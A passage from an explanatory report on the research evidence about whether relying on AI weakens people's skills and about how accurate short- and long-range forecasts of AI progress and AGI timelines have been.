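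The Norwegian result is good evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment. The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. But the two measures differ, and six doctors is a very small sample. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, which would make a decline in their own skill less likely.

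Training with AI could even be an advantage. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had started out with detection software later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so this is weak evidence.

### What decides whether AI helps or harms

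Giving hints instead of answers has the best support, because the Turkish team assigned it at random. Hints prevented the loss on the exam but didn't produce a gain. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports another experiment, with 274 people, in which ChatGPT-written hints produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help.

People can also ask an ordinary chatbot for hints instead of answers. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the control group, which was never offered the AI. The 12% who were offered the AI but didn't use it solved 89%. Leaving the AI unused doesn't improve anyone's skill at fractions, so these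 groups probably differed in motivation or skill to begin with, even though their pretest scores were similar. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

People use AI in very different ways. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. An average effect for all students who use AI combines these two kinds of use.

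Attempting a problem before asking for help probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. It was a common feature of the tools in the trial at 19 universities, but the trial could not test its effect separately. In the MIT study, people who had written without tools and then switched to ChatGPT remembered more of their essays, but they were only part of a group of 18.

The role of existing skill is the least certain. An expert has already learned the basics and can recognise a bad answer, while a beginner may use AI to avoid the practice that would make them an expert. A planned test in the Turkish study found little sign that the effect differed between kinds of student. The chatbots helped weaker students most during practice, but the gap between strong and weak students was no smaller on the exam.

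### Predictions for the next decade and beyond

Many experts expect AI to change how people think over the long run. *Being Human in 2035*, a 2025 report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, presents the views of 301 technology experts. Of these, 61% expected the overall change in people's "essence" by 2035 to be deep or revolutionary. Half thought the changes would be about equally for better and worse, 23% mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better.

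The experts were more often pessimistic than optimistic about people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, but more often optimistic about their curiosity and capacity to learn.

The center invited experts it knew of and heard from those who chose to reply, so the shares describe these 301 people, not experts in general. The questions also covered things that have no agreed measure, such as how willing people are to think deeply, so nobody will be able to check in 2035 who was right. The canvassing is a useful list of what well-informed people worry about, but it is weak evidence that any of it will happen.

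Some philosophers reject the assumption behind this worry, that people's tools are separate from their minds. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind. On this view, people have always thought with the help of tools, and testing someone without their tools is a little like testing Otto without his notebook.

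The argument is a good reason to take performance with AI seriously, because a person who always has a tool loses little by being worse without it. But it works less well for AI than for the notebook, because Otto wrote his entries himself and accepted them as true when he did so, whereas a chatbot's answer may be new to the person who relies on it. Somebody also has to notice when the tool is wrong. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot, because they still need to be able to fly when it fails.

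### Calculators, satellite navigation and search engines

People who expect AI to do little harm often point out that earlier generations worried about calculators. The evidence on calculators is mostly reassuring. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average students back. American 9- and 13-year-olds' average mathematics scores on national tests also rose between 1978 and 2012, as calculators became common in schools. Many other things changed in those years, so the rise shows only that calculators did not cause a general collapse.

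A calculator's user still has to decide what to calculate, but AI can read the question, choose the method and write out the solution, and those are most of the skills a mathematics exercise is meant to teach. The fourth-grade exception may therefore be the more relevant result for AI, since children of that age are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

Satellite navigation gives more cause for concern. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more did worse when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used it most in the meantime had declined more. Thirteen people are far too few to settle the question, and they chose for themselves how much to use it. Still, this is one of the few studies of any such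 tool that followed the same people for years. Satellite navigation usually tells drivers every turn to take, much as a chatbot gives full answers to people who never ask for just a hint. But it replaces only one skill, while AI can take over parts of almost any mental task.

Some well-known findings about search engines have not held up. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) reported that people remembered facts less well when they expected a computer to save them. They also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, based on a delay in naming the colours of computer-related words. In 2018 a large project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce the colour-naming result. The memory result has fared better, although Schooler and Storm (2021) found that it depended on people having reason to trust that the computer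 would keep the information.

A search engine returns pages that a person still has to read and compare, while a chatbot returns a finished answer. The MIT study is one of the few to test both, and its search engine users could quote from the essays they had written, while its ChatGPT users could not. The sample was tiny, but the result is what one would expect from this difference.

None of the three tools caused the general mental decline that some people feared, but each took over only a small part of thinking. Their history is a reason to doubt the most sweeping predictions about AI, though it is little evidence of what happens to a student who hands over whole assignments for years.

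### Why short studies cannot settle the long-run question

Most of the experiments lasted between 15 minutes and one academic term. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many of them, found no significant difference between shorter and longer trials. That is mildly reassuring, but none of those trials lasted long enough to show what happens after several years.

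A simple model shows how little a short trial can reveal. Suppose that people lose a fixed share d of a skill each month if they never practise, and that their usual practice exactly makes up for this. If AI takes over a share a of that practice, the share of the skill they have lost after t months is

loss = a(1 - (1 - d)^t)

| Practice taken over by AI | Skill lost each month without practice | Loss after 3 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
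|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3% | 11% | 46% |
| 6% | 20% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

A three-month trial would find a 3% loss in both cases, and a loss that small could easily go undetected. Ten years later, one group has lost nearly half the skill and the other has lost little more than it had in the first year. The model also leaves out possible benefits. People may spend the time they save on harder problems, or practise more because an AI tutor is available in the evening. Early gains can fade, just as early losses can grow, so the good results at 19 universities don't prove a lasting benefit any more than the Turkish results prove a lasting harm. Li and colleagues observed few classes a second or third time.

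*PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring system over ten years, the longest record so far. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. This is the best sign yet that the short-term effect can last outside an experiment. But the pandemic had disrupted many students' education shortly before, and this kind of data cannot fully separate its effects from those of AI.

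### A study that could

A better test would follow the same people for at least five years and measure all three outcomes every year. Participants would do one set of tasks with AI and a similar set without it, under supervision. Then they would study a new subject unaided for a few days and take a test on it, which would measure whether they could still learn alone.

The researchers could randomly assign schools or training programmes to different ways of using AI, such as tools that give hints or a fixed number of hours of unaided practice each week, because they couldn't keep half the participants away from AI for five years. They would use logs of what people asked the AI instead of participants' own reports. Near the end of the study, some participants could go without AI for several months to test whether any lost skills return, since a skill that returns within weeks is a much smaller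 loss than one that never does.

Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. If 40% dropped out over the years, it would have to start with about 2,600 in each group, or more if it assigned whole schools to groups, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. Studying professionals would be easier. Norway already records colonoscopy results in a national registry, so researchers there could follow doctors for a decade at little extra cost.

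AI would keep changing during the study. GPT Base got half of the Turkish students' problems wrong in 2023, while models released since rarely fail at school mathematics, which makes copying more tempting and harder to catch. Results about a particular chatbot would be out of date before the study ended, so it would be better to compare ways of using AI that are likely to outlast any one model. It would also help to start soon, because students who began school after 2022 may never have practised without AI within reach, and each year fewer people still in education have practised without it.

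## How accurate have short-range and long-range forecasts been?

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check than forecasts of how people will think, because many capability forecasts name a test and a date, and some of those dates have passed.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

score = (p - o)²

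Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides an example from a tournament that the institute, which studies how well people predict, held in 2022 for 169 experts and superforecasters. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, so their scores are

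(0.023 - 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 - 1)² = 0.84

If the event had not happened, both groups would have scored below 0.01. One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 2.3% chance should still happen about one time in 43. A forecaster's average score over many questions is much better evidence.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she instead says 10% to sound sceptical or 50% to play safe, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

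The Brier score heavily penalizes forecasts that get the date slightly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician developed with Claude came less than eleven months after McLau's deadline, but McLau's score would be the same if no such proof ever appeared.

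### Why long-run forecasts rarely get a score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked many forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found few and could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and whether it came true depends on whether a chess computer counts. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

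Even precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so we can't tell how confident forecasters were when they were wrong. Forecasts also rarely came with a simple baseline, such as an extended trend, to show how hard the question was. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had later checked their accuracy, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

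Forecasts of AGI have a further problem, because people may disagree about whether it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by asking its panelists when most of them will agree that AGI exists. That question will have a clear answer, but the answer will depend on the panelists' opinions as well as on AI. Such questions are also easy to misinterpret. According to a note on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the institute revised its first report after critics found an error in how it had treated one such question.

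### Short-range forecasts of AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI test results.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
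| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. But the four results are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have underestimated progress on all four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was more accurate than a program that simply extended current trends.

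A later survey had a similar result. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the progress experts expected between 2026 and the end of 2030 amounted to about three more right answers.

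In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. A chart that Naam reproduced in November puts that model's horizon at four hours, above both medians.

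People who already expected fast AI progress have forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
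| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

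Accuracy in short-range forecasts does not show that the same people are right about the long run. In this survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on use

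Forecasters have often underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. The AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks but overestimated public concern.

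There are clear exceptions. Those respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately partly because they have less reliable data to extrapolate from. That would explain larger errors in both directions, but not why so many people expect AI's effects on society too early. A more likely cause is that they assume a system that does well on a test is ready for use, when benchmark scores have been well ahead of performance on real work.

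### How AI 2027 has done

Few forecasts have been checked in as much detail as *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario's leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June, while OpenAI reached it in October.

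The 65% also depends on how the authors chose to grade their own work. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was slightly ahead of a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but it advanced at only 66% of the pace of the path in their published graph, which contained an error. The authors disclosed all this and published their calculations, so readers can try other choices.

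The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. By late 2025, they thought it had grown to about the level they had originally estimated for the start of that year. In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic imply about 1.6 times in October, though they measure progress on benchmarks and are very uncertain.

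In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in its scenario. It had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the rise is only weak evidence that events were catching up with the scenario. The project's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this.

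The scenario's good grades for 2025 are weak evidence for its boldest predictions, because its curves become steeper later. In a typical path from its model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's four hours in April, the horizon would have to double about every eight weeks. METR's tasks are too short to show whether that has happened.

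### When do forecasters expect AGI?

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder". Other well-known forecasts give dates decades later, but for different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Progress is as fast as technically feasible (stated from August) | Mid-2028 |
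| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | – | 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, early 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | – | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
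| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |

The earliest date in the table is for an AI that can write software, not for AGI. The AI Futures Project expects AGI later and defines it as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

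The conditions attached to a forecast can shift its date by years. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree by then, they gave a 50% chance that it would do so by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers imply an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 50% only in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that neither governments nor companies slow AI down, but companies have already begun to do so.

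Differences in definition explain much of the spread, but not all of it. The AI Digest and AI Impacts surveys used nearly the same definition, yet their medians are 17 years apart. The AI Digest respondents were mostly people who follow AI forecasting and expect rapid change, while AI Impacts surveyed published researchers. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since the researchers answered in 2023.

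### How the dates have moved

The median forecast in the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress.

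According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI timelines later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

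Such dates are unstable because they depend heavily on uncertain inputs. In its August update, the AI Futures Project proposed a simple model in which AI's speed-up of coding, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.5, the date moves five months later. If the doubling time is ten months, it moves to early 2030. One of the main sources for the doubling time is staff surveys, which are poor evidence of how much AI helps.

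Sceptics sometimes say that AGI is always about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite a small set of old predictions in which people tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. The institute's experts and the 2023 AI Impacts respondents fit this pattern, since both groups put it 24 years ahead. The Metaculus forecast doesn't fit, because it fell from 50 years ahead to about seven.

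### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

The best test of forecasting over decades comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts and generalists which countries would declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. These things change slowly, so forecasters had a reasonable chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy was lower the further ahead the forecast, and it declined faster for borders.

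*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) adds that the nuclear specialists kept their advantage at every probability threshold for a warning. This means they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and didn't just issue more warnings. But Tetlock and colleagues stress that the samples were small and the forecasters were rushed. AI capability also changes much faster than borders do, so this result is closer to a best case for AI forecasting than a typical one.

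One check on long-run forecasts does not require waiting. If an event has the same chance f in every period, its chance of happening within T periods is

1 - (1 - f)^T

Someone who thinks an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in each five-year period should give it a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. A forecaster whose 5-year and 25-year forecasts hardly differ needs to explain why the risk would fade.

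Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) reviewed old technology forecasts and also found that those with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In 2002, Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Judges thought that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but that about 80% of those in computing and communication had. Muehlhauser is cautious about this literature and was not convinced by the random-guessing baseline that Fye's team used.

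Quantitative forecasts can still be badly wrong when one input is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of about 2050 for when AI developers would be able to afford as much computation as a machine might need to match the human brain. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computation but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Updated versions of such models give dates around 2030.

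### What each horizon can support

Near-term forecasts work best when they predict results on a fixed test one or two years ahead and past results show a trend. Even then, individual experts did not beat the trend on average, so a forecaster should start from it and have a good reason to depart from it. Forecasts of public opinion or AI use need wider margins of error.

Long-run forecasts predict the direction and eventual scale of change better than its timing. Cotra's model was a useful guide to the enormous growth in computing, even though its median now looks too late. Scale is harder to predict than direction, as the dispute over economic growth shows, but forecasters can at least identify which assumptions lead to a large effect. Nobody can measure the relevant growth rates well enough to tell whether AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2047.

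Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy only if people make different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's date has a typical error of s years, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is

s · √(r + (1 - r)/n)

If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically off by one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1 years, about the same as with two independent forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median made forecasts much more accurate overall, but it could not correct the forecasts on AI questions, where almost everyone had erred in the same direction.

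Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, forecasting websites and computing models all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, because many of the people involved follow the same charts from METR and Epoch AI and read one another's forecasts. If time horizons turn out to be a poor guide to real work, most of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

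The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project's August update, in which three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who used different data, such as records of work inside companies, and wrote down their forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
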